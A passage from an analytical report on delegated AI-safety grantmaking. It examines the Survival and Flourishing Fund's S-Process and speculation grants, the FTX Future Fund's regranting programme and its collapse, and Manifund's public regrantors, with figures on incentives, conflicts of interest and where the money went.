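At the first meeting, the recommenders voted on the conflicts of interest that members had declared. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not give the applicant any money. This hurts an applicant less than it might on a committee, because another recommender can still fund it. But Mowshowitz had to withdraw from the decision on Lightcone, an organisation he would have funded, and believes it received noticeably less as a result. An applicant whose only champion has a conflict may get nothing.

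#### Pressures on applicants

Mowshowitz also explained how an organisation could improve its chances, partly because he feared that otherwise only insiders would know. He advised asking for a lot of money, because of how recommenders drew their curves. In 2021 they set three things for each project: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between, with a straight line as the default.

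A recommender might value the first dollar to each of two projects at 1.0, where one project could use $100,000 and the other $1 million. If the recommender's budget runs out when the next dollar is worth 0.5, the small project gets $50,000, half of what it needs, and the large one gets $500,000. If the small project adds vague plans for a second $100,000, its grant doubles to $100,000. Recommenders could change the shape of the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they had not corrected nearly enough.

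He also saw pressure to tell a familiar story about how the project would help, to associate with people the recommenders trusted, and to avoid any visible risk of harm. Money was plentiful in 2021, and none of the six recommenders would have spent the whole $9.6 million if deciding alone, because they could not find enough good projects. An applicant therefore mainly had to be a better use of the money than saving it, and a safe, respectable project could meet that standard as easily as an ambitious one. This conflicts with the process's aim of rewarding excitement. The algorithm allows a recommender to back an odd project but does not increase anyone's desire to do so.

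Applicants seem to have taken the advice. When Mowshowitz served again in 2024, he found many of them asking for far more than they had ever spent and stressing their links to credible people. By then the app had changed to let recommenders draw a curve from several straight segments, so they could give an organisation's first $100,000 a very high value and everything after it almost none. Mowshowitz went through the applications again to correct for inflated requests, and he knew that a large request had backfired with at least one recommender. He still guessed that asking for more helped applicants on average, though less than before.

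#### Openings for strategic valuation

Recommenders can gain by misstating their views. Suppose two recommenders with equal budgets both rank the same $50,000 project first. If they enter their true values, they take turns paying for it and spend about $25,000 each. If one enters a low value instead, the other pays the full $50,000, and the one who understated has $25,000 more for projects that nobody else likes. Since the app displays the likely result before the figures are final, a recommender can see when understating a value would work.

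Mowshowitz says that he and, as far as he could tell, his colleagues tried not to do this. They also had selfish reasons not to, since Tallinn could cut the budget of anyone who gamed the process and not invite them back. But these safeguards depend on reputation and good manners, and they weaken if a recommender cares intensely about one project or does not expect to serve again.

Recommenders can enter numbers that misrepresent their beliefs even when they aren't being strategic. Mowshowitz argues that if they had entered what they really believed, the best projects would have scored many times higher than the good ones. Nobody entered numbers like that, and the values served mostly to rank the projects. This spreads money more widely than the recommenders' beliefs would justify. If the first recommender in the example had valued B's first dollar at 0.01 instead of 0.6, A would have received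 all $150,000.

#### When one recommender is excited and another is alarmed

A more serious problem is that the process in 2021 gave a project a value of zero whether a recommender thought it useless or dangerous. A single enthusiast could therefore fund something that the other five thought harmful. This is a version of what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each act alone, the one who acts is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the benefits. If each of six recommenders had an independent one-in-ten chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one would do so would be 47%.

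Discussion among recommenders reduces this risk. In 2021, several organisations lost the support of recommenders who had favoured them after other recommenders warned about possible harm. Recommenders could also, in theory, issue an ultimatum, though nobody did. Another rule let any recommender keep a grant off the public list without stopping the payment. The recommenders voted unanimously to give up this power, because anyone who had it and did not use it would seem to endorse every grant.

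The fund later began marking a grant with one asterisk if one recommender publicly disowned it, and two if two or more did. In 2025, a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio had two asterisks. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz had suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, so that the software could weigh one person's fear of a grant against another's enthusiasm. But he also saw that the more recommenders' numbers affect each other's grants, the more a recommender gains by exaggerating.

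### The Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks

In 2024 the fund doubled the number of recommenders to twelve, with six on the Main Track and three on each of two new tracks, for freedom and fairness. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not needlessly determine people's chances in life, and a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from the powerful. Advanced AI could help or harm both freedom and fairness. The fund worried that a group looking for consensus might neglect both values, because each tends to be championed by either the political left or the right. It stresses that neither track exists to support a political side.

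Applicants can flag their application for either new track, but every eligible application goes to all twelve recommenders. The tracks are therefore more like groups of recommenders chosen for their values than separate budgets for separate subjects. Tallinn doesn't need experts to decide how much he values freedom, but he has delegated part of that judgment, perhaps because working out what freedom requires of AI policy is partly technical.

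Mowshowitz, who served on the Freedom Track in 2024, found the idea hard to apply. He could not tell whether freedom favoured strict rules now or the harsher ones that might follow if nobody acted. When he asked how much weight to give the theme, he was told to give it some, but not to the exclusion of everything else. Few applications made a strong case about freedom, so he rated those few higher and otherwise funded what he thought best. The split also meant he could compare notes with only two other recommenders.

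That was a handicap because he had well over 100 applicants to assess, more than twice as many as in 2021, and about $1 million depended on his decisions. He read most applications once and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with even the promising applicants. He felt most confident when he could verify an impressive piece of work himself, or when someone he trusted was involved or vouched for the project. He admits this gave insiders an advantage he could not fully correct.

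The same year, the fund added a thirteenth, artificial judge called the Synthetic Mean Recommender. It allocates its own budget using the average of everyone's curves, so a project like D in the example, which everybody mildly likes, now has some chance of a grant. In 2024 the average gave every recommender's curves equal weight, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). In 2025 the fund weighted the curves to give every recommender equal influence, which presumably stops someone who enters larger numbers from counting for more.

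Recommendations in the 2025 round totaled $34.33 million, although the fund had expected to distribute $10 million to $20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down this sum by the judges who recommended it. The last column below shows each track's total divided by its number of recommenders.

| Judges | Expected | Recommended | Average per recommender |
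|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none given | $3.58 million | – |

The average Freedom recommender directed almost eight times as much money as the average Fairness recommender. In 2021, the most any recommender directed was only about twice the least, excluding money held for later. Tallinn may have preferred the Freedom recommenders' choices, or the Fairness recommenders may have found fewer projects they considered worth funding.

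Some of the Freedom Track's money went to applications that had not flagged freedom. Applications that had flagged it, alone or together with fairness, received a total of $11.82 million from all sources, so at least $2 million of what the Freedom recommenders directed must have gone to others. Their largest recommendation was $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which the Main Track gave $46,000. A year earlier, the institute's whole recommendation had been $54,000. Its plans and finances may have changed, but an organisation deciding whether to hire would have found it hard to predict either figure.

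The 88 published recommendations bear out the rule about enthusiasm. For 30 of them, all the money came from one track, with nothing from the other two or from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to 57 of the 88. One track's support may come from two or three people, so the published list does not show how many grants had only one supporter.

About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, new that year, which an organisation can claim only by raising money elsewhere. Each organisation chose its own matching rate. FAR AI, a research non-profit, chose 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars and needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000. The algorithm gave a higher valuation to applicants who accepted a pledge, because it counted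 the outside money as part of the benefit.

The recommenders' curves can also guide other donors after Tallinn's money has been allocated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports two reruns of the simulation, one as if Tallinn had given $5 million more and one as if he had given $15 million more. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), which tests what advanced AI systems can do, would have received an extra $220,000 in the first case and $1.21 million in the second. A donor who follows these results also adopts Tallinn's opinion of the recommenders, because the reruns use his curves to divide the extra money among them.

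### Speculation grants as a first filter

A round takes months, and some applicants cannot wait that long, so the fund gives individual budgets to people it calls speculators, who can approve a speculation grant within weeks. The first speculators had about $4 million between them. The fund cautioned in its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* that these grants might not match its long-term vision, because individuals chose them. By early 2025, about 40 speculators had about $20 million between them. A typical budget was $400,000 and the average was about $500,000, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*.

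A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the main round later recommends. If the round recommends more than the advance, the organisation receives the difference; otherwise it keeps the whole advance and receives nothing more. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the round recommended $289,000, and it kept the larger sum.

After each round the fund tops up the speculators' budgets according to how the recommenders rate their grants. It calls the promise of a top-up an impact future, by analogy with a financial contract that pays out according to a later price. The unit of account is the most valuable dollar that Tallinn grants in the round, which counts as 1, and every other dollar counts for that much or less. Tallinn also decides how much to spend on all the top-ups together. Each grant then earns:

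top-up = value of the grant × (total spent on top-ups ÷ total value of all speculation grants)

In the fund's example, a speculator named Alice starts with $200,000 and approves a grant of $50,000. The fund later uses the recommenders' curves to value that grant at $33,000. Tallinn has set the total for top-ups at three times the total value of the grants, so Alice receives 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, and her new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. She never owns any of this money. If she is also a recommender in the round, the fund removes her valuations before it rates her grants.

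With a multiplier of three, a speculator gains whenever the recommenders value a grant at more than a third of its cost. If Tallinn instead spends exactly as much on top-ups as the speculators gave away, speculators gain only from grants of above-average value per dollar, and their other grants shrink their budgets. Over several rounds, money should move towards speculators whose choices the recommenders like. This gives Tallinn a record of each speculator's judgment, but the record measures agreement with the recommenders and provides little evidence of whether the projects worked.

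Speculation grants became more important once the fund made them the normal way into the main round. Since 2024, the fund has guaranteed consideration only to applicants with a speculation grant, and Mowshowitz puts the minimum at $10,000. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do. More than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, according to the fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

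The recommenders need a filter. In 2025 they faced about 120 proposals, according to a reply from the fund's side to the critique *SFF is very suboptimal*, and about 200 in 2026. For the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) asked recommenders only to skim every application that had a speculation grant. Mowshowitz, who is also a speculator, thinks the filter greatly raised the average quality of what he read in 2024. It is also easy to pass in one respect, because an applicant has to persuade only one of about 40 speculators to commit a small part of their budget.

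The top-ups, however, give a speculator who wants a larger budget a reason to back projects the recommenders will like and pass over an odd one, even if she believes in it. A recommender who might have championed that project may then never see it. Five of the nine recommenders who gave their names in 2025 were also on the fund's public list of speculators that February, so the two opinions on an application are less independent than the two-stage design suggests.

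Some speculators back projects that the recommenders rate poorly. In 2024, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 in speculation grants, while its recommendation in the main round was $53,000. The next year, it received another $235,000 in speculation grants and a recommendation of $85,000.

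## The FTX Future Fund's regrantors, 2022

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets to spend on projects of their choice. They resembled the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators, except that there was no later main round in which other judges reconsidered the same projects. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, through its charitable foundation. Nick Beckstead, the first head of the Long-Term Future Fund, co-wrote the announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022).

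The main argument for the programme was that a hundred people in different universities, companies and social circles hear about far more projects than a small staff does. Staff also hoped to learn who was good at making grants, so that they could trust those people with more money later.

### How the programme worked

The pilot began at the end of February with 21 invited regrantors. Most were to get budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. Anyone who wanted to join the next group had to recommend at least one grant and fill in a short form, and people could also nominate others. Staff looked for expertise in the fund's areas, good judgment and varied contacts, and favored people who did not already have easy access to money. They warned that many of the effective altruists they most admired would not get a budget. This approach makes sense if the aim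 is to hear about new opportunities, but less prominent people probably have shorter records for a funder to check.

By early April there were more than 100 regrantors, according to a June update from the FTX Future Fund (2022). Their budgets now started at $100,000, with most towards the lower end, and the fund had set aside over $100 million in total. More than 50 other people had no budget but could suggest grants, and staff gave their suggestions some deference. Staff assigned people to the two groups partly at random, to try out both versions and to avoid quarrels about who had been chosen.

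A regrantor found a project, dealt with the grantee and sent a recommendation to the fund. Staff then checked the recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest, effects on the community and consistency with the fund's charitable status. They usually decided within 72 hours. They were less willing to approve money for organisations that effective altruist donors already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things.

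The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants were. Part of the payment depended on whether the fund later supported projects the regrantors had started. Staff could also increase the budgets of regrantors whose grants they wanted to see more of. Like the top-ups for speculators, these rewards favoured delegates who agreed with a later judge, in this case the same staff whose blind spots the regrantors were supposed to cover.

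### Where the money went

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It also ran an open call for applications, and its staff made grants on their own initiative. The fund published no separate total for AI safety, so the table uses its broader category for AI.

| Source of the grant | Grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
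| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

(The columns do not add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures.)

Regrantors directed less than a quarter of the money overall but about half of the money for AI, and made 60 of the 76 AI grants. Staff focused on other areas, including about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10 million for a company developing a Covid-19 vaccine. Staff also gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to make its own grants, and described this as regranting through an organisation instead of individuals.

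The largest regrant listed was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant called Elicit with a language model. Ought hoped to make AI safer by having people supervise the steps of a system's reasoning. If the fund counted this grant under AI, the other 59 AI regrants averaged around $100,000. They probably included up to $490,000 for a nine-week course in machine learning safety for as many as 100 students, $50,000 in prizes for detecting hidden behaviour in neural networks, and $37,500 for Thomas Kwa to do safety research. More than 20 students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research or study, mostly in AI safety.

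Across all subjects, 110 of the 168 regrants were for less than $50,000, and these totaled $2 million. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more totaled $23 million. The argument about local knowledge best fits small grants to unknown people, but most of the money went to a few large projects.

### What the staff learned

Staff were more excited about regranting than about anything else they had tried. They thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the regrant opportunities, and that these were about as good as their other grants. In their favourite example, from biosecurity, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund him to work on the subject full time. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

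But the claim about new opportunities concerns the number of grants, and most of the grants were small, so it could be true even if staff already knew about most of the projects that received large sums. At least one large regrant, a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, went to a company that had also applied through the open call.

Staff also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. They took this as a sign that regrantors were not wasting money, but it also means that only about $6 million depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over their own. For the rest, regrantors mainly helped by finding projects to fund. That is valuable, and a funder can tell fairly easily whether regrantors are doing it, but it is weaker evidence that they could judge projects better than staff could.

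More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money. The fund had also sought ideas through public forms and a competition, but found these less useful than it had hoped. The results therefore came from a fairly small number of active people, and it is hard to say whether choosing them carefully or giving them money mattered more.

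The open call disappointed staff, who had hoped that sympathetic outsiders, such as founders of technology companies, would start new projects. It attracted more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and staff funded 4% of them. Most of the promising applications came from people already in the field or in effective altruism. One commenter pointed out that three weeks is very little time for an outsider with a full-time job to plan a project. Another had not heard about the call until mid-April, after it had closed.

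It also took about twice as much staff time as they had expected, much of it spent on borderline cases. First reviewers scored each application out of 10, and about a fifth received 6 or more. Staff funded 18% of that group, which works out at roughly 60 of the 69 grants. They could have ignored the other four-fifths of the applications and lost fewer than ten grants. (Professor Lionel Levine's $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell was a notable success of the call in AI.)

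Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call. A similar comparison put the value of other activities per unit of time at more than twice the open call's, and a commenter asked whether it included the regrantors' time. If it didn't, some of the saving came from moving work from the fund's staff to a hundred part-time regrantors. The comparison also leaves out the effort of applicants, who spent far more on an open call than on a conversation with a regrantor.

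Staff thought that their own grants were good and quick to make, but that other funders would have paid for the best of them anyway.

### Unnamed regrantors and grants to acquaintances

The fund published lists of grants but not the names of its regrantors. When a reader asked for the names in March, a staff member posting as leopold replied that there were no plans to publish them for now. In the discussion of the June update, another reader wanted to look up regrantors by subject and email them. Other commenters defended the secrecy because they thought applicants would flood the regrantors with requests, or read a regrantor's whole blog and design a project to please them. In another case of the unilateralist's curse, people with a harmful project could also ask one regrantor after another until somebody agreed.

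One defender of the secrecy added that a regrantor known to have money could never be sure why people were being friendly. A former grantmaker had told this commenter that they left the job partly because of flattery. The commenter admitted that secrecy made favouritism easier and weakened accountability, but thought the open call had balanced this by giving strangers another way to seek funding. Staff had just decided not to run another open call for at least a couple of months. As a compromise, the commenter suggested that regrantors anonymously describe what they were looking for and attach an application form.

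Readers also asked about grants to acquaintances. A donor who already funded AI alignment work said a ban would have blocked several of his most promising grants, because he had found them through personal connections. He proposed labelling such grants clearly and staking the regrantor's reputation on them. In reply, leopold and Beckstead's team said regrantors could fund people they knew, and a varied network was part of what made a good regrantor. Regrantors had to disclose conflicts of interest, and staff could refuse a grant that made them uncomfortable.

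The reply is reasonable, since much local knowledge is about particular people. But regrantors whose names are secret cannot publicly stake their reputations on their grants. Outsiders could see that a student had received $10,000 but could not find out whether the regrantor was the student's supervisor, housemate or neither. The secrecy also kept other funders from learning which regrantors chose well. Manifund, which credits the Future Fund with pioneering regranting, later adopted the model but made regrantors' names public.

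### The review planned for October

The trial was to last until the end of September, after which staff would systematically review the grants and decide whether to continue. They were also developing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of everything they funded. In June they said it was too early to tell whether the new projects and the newcomers to the field would do well.

Even careful reviewers in October would have struggled to identify the best regrantors. If about 50 people made the 168 grants, they averaged three or four each. Suppose a skilled regrantor has a 20% chance of a major success with each grant and an ordinary one has 10%. After four grants, 59% of skilled regrantors would have at least one success, but so would 34% of ordinary ones. One success would therefore be weak evidence of skill, and it would take years to know whether most projects had succeeded.

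One commenter on the June update suggested stronger tests. The fund could score proposals, accept those above a threshold, and a few years later compare projects just above the line with those just below it, since the two groups should have started out much alike. It could also approve some borderline grants at random. A third idea was to use the random element in the choice of regrantors, as economists use the random assignment of court cases to judges. That comparison is looser because judges are assigned their cases, whereas regrantors looked for their own, so a difference between two regrantors' results could come from what they happened to hear about.

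FTX collapsed in November 2022, before there was evidence of how well the regrantors had chosen. The staff who knew which regrantor had made which grant resigned, and the fund could no longer reward regrantors by funding their projects again. The grants also became harder to evaluate, because a project that stopped in 2023 may have been a poor choice or may only have lost its funding.

### The collapse and the claims for repayment

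The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), they referred to "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The regrantors' expertise did not protect grantees from FTX's collapse. A regrantor might know which student would become a good alignment researcher but not whether FTX was solvent or honest, and assessing FTX was not part of the job. Staff screened each grant for harm the project might do, but the danger came from the source of the money. Dividing the budget among a hundred people limited the damage one person's bad judgment could do, but every grant still depended on the same company. When FTX failed, well-chosen projects lost their funding along with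 the rest.

Grantees who had already received their money also risked having to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, the estate, which gathers a failed company's assets for its creditors, can reclaim some payments the company made before it failed. These can include grants that a charity has already spent in full as the donor intended.

Effective Ventures, the umbrella organisation that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the largest known repayment by an effective altruist group. According to its *EV updates*, its British and American charities together paid the estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The law firm Mintz, which Effective Ventures hired to investigate, found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, also returned all its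 FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

Groups that had spent less of their FTX money could repay it more easily. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, had received $1.25 million and still had most of it. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that ARC would set it aside and return it once it could do so responsibly. Other supporters were happy to replace the money, and Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a grant of the same amount that November. ARC said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that most could expect about 118% of their claims.

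Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and is headed by Oliver Habryka, was in a much worse position. It had received about $4 million and had spent almost all of it on offices and forums by the time FTX failed. Habryka says that Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, most of its reserves, and that the estate refused without a counter-offer and sued. The claim came to about $5 million because it included a $1 million deposit that Habryka says Lightcone never owned. He had asked other funders for money to repay the estate, but Open Philanthropy declined. A critic replied that the money had at least furthered the charity's mission, while the victims had got nothing from it. Lightcone and the estate seem to have settled since. An anonymous forum user, CinnasVerses, quotes a line, apparently from Lightcone, crediting "Jaan" (presumably Tallinn) with helping to fund a settlement.

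People with small grants mostly had to wait. The estate had until November 2024 to sue, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, although the expiry did not protect anyone who had agreed to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad might remain exposed under their own countries' laws, and one in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain. Once the deadline had passed, another grantee, whose grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue, gave the whole amount to GiveDirectly and a fund for GiveWell's top charities.

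## Manifund's public regrantors, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Manifund revived regranting with about $2 million, including $1.5 million from an anonymous donor. The Future Fund had set aside roughly fifty times as much for regranting. Manifund announced 14 regrantors, with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each to spend over about six months. Unlike the Future Fund's regrantors, they were volunteers and worked in public. The website shows each grant's regrantor, recipient and size, along with the regrantor's reasons for making it. Anyone can see a regrantor's remaining budget or add to it. The profile of Joel Becker, a regrantor since 2023, shows a balance of $99,164.

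Austin Chen, formerly of Manifold Markets, founded Manifund, which has run the programme every year since.

### One grant from proposal to payment

In January 2024 the regrantor Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project on removing dangerous knowledge from AI models. Alex Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nat Li, an undergraduate there, led the project. They planned to create a set of questions to test whether a model has knowledge a person would need to make a weapon or attack a computer network, then look for "unlearning" methods that remove this knowledge and keep the rest. The money was for consultants and contractors to write the questions.

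Hendrycks explained his decision on the project's public Manifund page, *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs*. He cited Pan's research record and the timing in favour of the grant, since the American government had just asked its standards institute to help write rules for powerful models. He was concerned that the project had many parts and little time. The researchers had estimated the cost at $280,000, and he had reviewed their budget. Under conflicts of interest he wrote, "I will be helping advise this project."

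Formally, a regrantor only recommends a grant, and Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. Rachel Weinberg, who checked this one, replied that research of this kind was clearly within Manifund's scope, but that she had to cut the grant to $190,000 because that was all the money left in the regrantors' shared pot. She did not mention the conflict of interest in her reply. She also did not assess whether the research was likely to work, a judgment Manifund leaves to the regrantor.

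Once staff approve a grant, the money goes into the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund also gets the grant agreement signed and makes the bank transfer. In urgent cases all this can take less than a week, according to Manifund (2025).

The questions became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Manifund (2026) calls it the standard test of hazardous knowledge in unlearning research and counts the grant among its best.

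### Conflicts of interest

Hendrycks had a closer tie to the benchmark than the word "advise" suggests. The proposal introduces Pan and Li in the third person but includes the line "I will also help advise this project", so Hendrycks seems to have written at least part of the application he recommended. According to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, the centre, which is Hendrycks's own organisation, and the company Scale AI convened the group of more than twenty institutions and companies that developed the benchmark. Li's publication list gives Hendrycks as one of the paper's two final authors, a position that usually marks the senior researchers. He may not have known in January how large his centre's part would be, and the money was for outside consultants. Still, donors could not have learned from the disclosure that the grant supported what became a project of the regrantor's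 own organisation.

Hendrycks later gave $250,000 to his centre's new online magazine, AI Frontiers, and became its editor-in-chief. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), a review of the programme by a new Manifund employee, listed the grant as a poor fit for regranting. Donors who admire Hendrycks's own work can give to his centre directly. Regranting is for donors who trust him to find and judge other people's work, and a grant to his own magazine doesn't require that. Hendrycks objected to being included and thought the WMDP grant, which had similar characteristics, was a fairer example because it had had time to show results.

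Manifund wants regrantors to fund people they know. In 2025 it said it was more excited by the grants that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made to people he had mentored at the training programme MATS than by his grant to MATS itself. Hubinger knows more about his students than another funder could learn from an application, but he also has more reason to want them to succeed. Readers can allow for this only if the regrantor discloses the relationship.

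Some regrantors disclose their ties to the organisations they fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, the programme's public ledger, records that Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and explained that her employer, the AI Futures Project, was working with Lightcone on new projects. Her colleague Thomas Larsen attached a conflict-of-interest note to his own $10,000 grant. Three other regrantors had each given $5,000 to the AI Futures Project's forecasting team in May 2025. Outsiders can find such links in the public record, but they have to know who works where.

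### Who becomes a regrantor

Manifund's 2025 announcement describes who gets a budget as "the most important choice Manifund & our donors face". That year, Manifund looked for regrantors with taste in projects and people, time to seek out grants (ideally at least five hours a month), and work that brings them into contact with promising people. It also wanted to cover more places and subjects, and mostly avoided existing grantmakers because they already had ways to fund what they liked. In a list of people it would like to fund in 2026, Manifund (2026) shortened the criteria to "taste, dealflow, and hustle", of which a regrantor needs at least one. It also became keener on professional grantmakers, reasoning that their employers turn down some grants as too small or too odd.

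Manifund's staff choose most regrantors. A donor can give to the programme as a whole and let staff divide the money, add to the budgets of particular regrantors, or nominate new ones. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs. Donors who pick regrantors themselves face Goldman's problem directly. Lajara, who was helping to allocate a fund, preferred Manifund to committees and planned to choose regrantors every three or four months by their recent grants and track records, though few grants show any results in that time.

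Weinberg, who approved the WMDP grant, was married to Chen, and the early decision to make her a regrantor with a $50,000 budget caused a dispute. An anonymous commenter on the 2023 announcement said that she was young, had no record as a grantmaker and seemed to owe the budget to the relationship. Chen answered that he and Weinberg each had $50,000 so that they could test the site as regrantors, and he invited readers to judge her grants. Others thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for a test. Chen disagreed because $10,000 pays one person for a month or two, which amounts to a single grant. His answer explains why Manifund's staff needed budgets, but it gives donors no reason to expect the staff to make good grants.

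By 2026 Manifund could draw on past results. Its list starts with former regrantors whose grants "looked good", and includes founders whose organisations had early Manifund money, such as Jesse Hoogland of the research group Timaeus. Founders can probably recognise other good founders, but when a funder decides which of its grantees succeeded and picks its next judges from among them, an error in its taste can persist for years. Manifund says it wants people who would bring in different fields, countries and age groups. The list names one person under that heading, a student on leave to work at an AI safety centre.

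The same list names several employees of AI companies. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have been lab employees who had taste but lacked cash, which they now have. In 2026 it therefore opened self-funded regranting to people with at least $50,000 to give, and asked lab employees to supply part of their own budgets. Leo Gao was the first to try this, making ten grants of $10,000. Self-funding helps donors whose money is in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that usually pays only established charities, because Manifund can pass the money to individuals and new projects. Manifund can also arrange loans and investments, and its general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account.

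When a regrantor supplies all the money herself, nobody has delegated anything, so no outsider has to judge her expertise. This avoids the novice/expert problem, but it doesn't help the software donor from the first section, who has money and no expertise. It also means that nobody can take away the regrantor's budget if she chooses badly.

### Where the money went

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million. The 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of these grants and $2.0 million. Manifund describes the aim of a regrant as "seeding early-stage projects with $5k-$50k".

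Most of the grants were small. About half were for $5,000 or less, including $600 to present a poster in Tokyo and $502 to bring a researcher from China to a conference. The 110 grants of about $10,000 or less add up to a little over a quarter of the money, and six grants of more than $50,000 make up about a third. Two regrantors, Becker and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, together directed about 40% of the money. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made the most grants, 38, averaging less than $6,000 each.

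The eight projects that received the most took about $1.11 million, or 56% of the cycle's money.

| Project | From regrantors | Regrantors |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, research on how to manage the arrival of superintelligent AI | $365,000 | 5 |
| Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney | $150,000 | 1 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 |
| Apart Research, a global research and training programme | $115,000 | 4 |
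| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | 2 |
| AI Digest, interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI | $97,000 | 4 |
| Research on AI systems that influence each other without any contact | $80,000 | 3 |
| A fellowship for AI bloggers at the magazine *Asterisk* | $70,000 | 2 |

Forethought, Lightcone, Apart and AI Digest were established projects whose work the regrantors already knew. Together they received about $710,000, more than a third of the cycle's money. The other four come closer to seeding, but not at the scale Manifund had in mind. Lyptus alone received three times the $50,000 upper limit.

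The regrantors gave reasons for supporting older organisations. Mangla wrote that Lightcone has a harder time with the usual funders, and Gavin Leech wrote that groups like Apart struggle to get institutional money. If they are right, those grants usefully filled gaps left by large funders, but they relied more on a regrantor's freedom to disagree with other funders than on private knowledge of unknown people. Marius Hobbhahn gave Lightcone $25,000, about half of his remaining budget. He wrote that the grant was outside what he had wanted to fund, which was individuals studying whether AI systems scheme against their users.

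Some large grants did depend on finding a new opportunity. Nanda gave $60,000 to the *Asterisk* fellowship and argued that other funders had overlooked it, so he didn't need to worry that better-informed funders had already turned it down.

### When a second regrantor adds evidence

Five regrantors supported Forethought. Goldman argues that the strength of agreement among experts depends less on their number than on how likely each would have been to agree if the project were poor. Nanda asked Forethought to apply and gave $200,000. The ledger lists the most recent grants first, which suggests that he gave before the other four, all in February 2026.

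Ethan Perez of Anthropic apparently gave last, but his $100,000 grant probably adds the most evidence. He wrote that Forethought's work had opened up research areas that he and some of his collaborators had not considered. Because he had used the work himself, he could judge its usefulness independently of Nanda. Alexandra Bates praised the group's strategic research when she gave $50,000, but it is unclear from her comment whether she formed that opinion before seeing Nanda's. The ledger lists no reasons for Mangla's $10,000 or Kidd's $5,000, and grants that small may reflect interest more than considered judgment. A donor should probably count two or three opinions in favour of Forethought rather than five.

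In March 2026, the regrantors Nanda, Perez, Mangla and Kidd each gave $10,000 to Transluce, which was seeking money for public oversight of AI. Identical sums in the same month suggest that they coordinated or copied one another.

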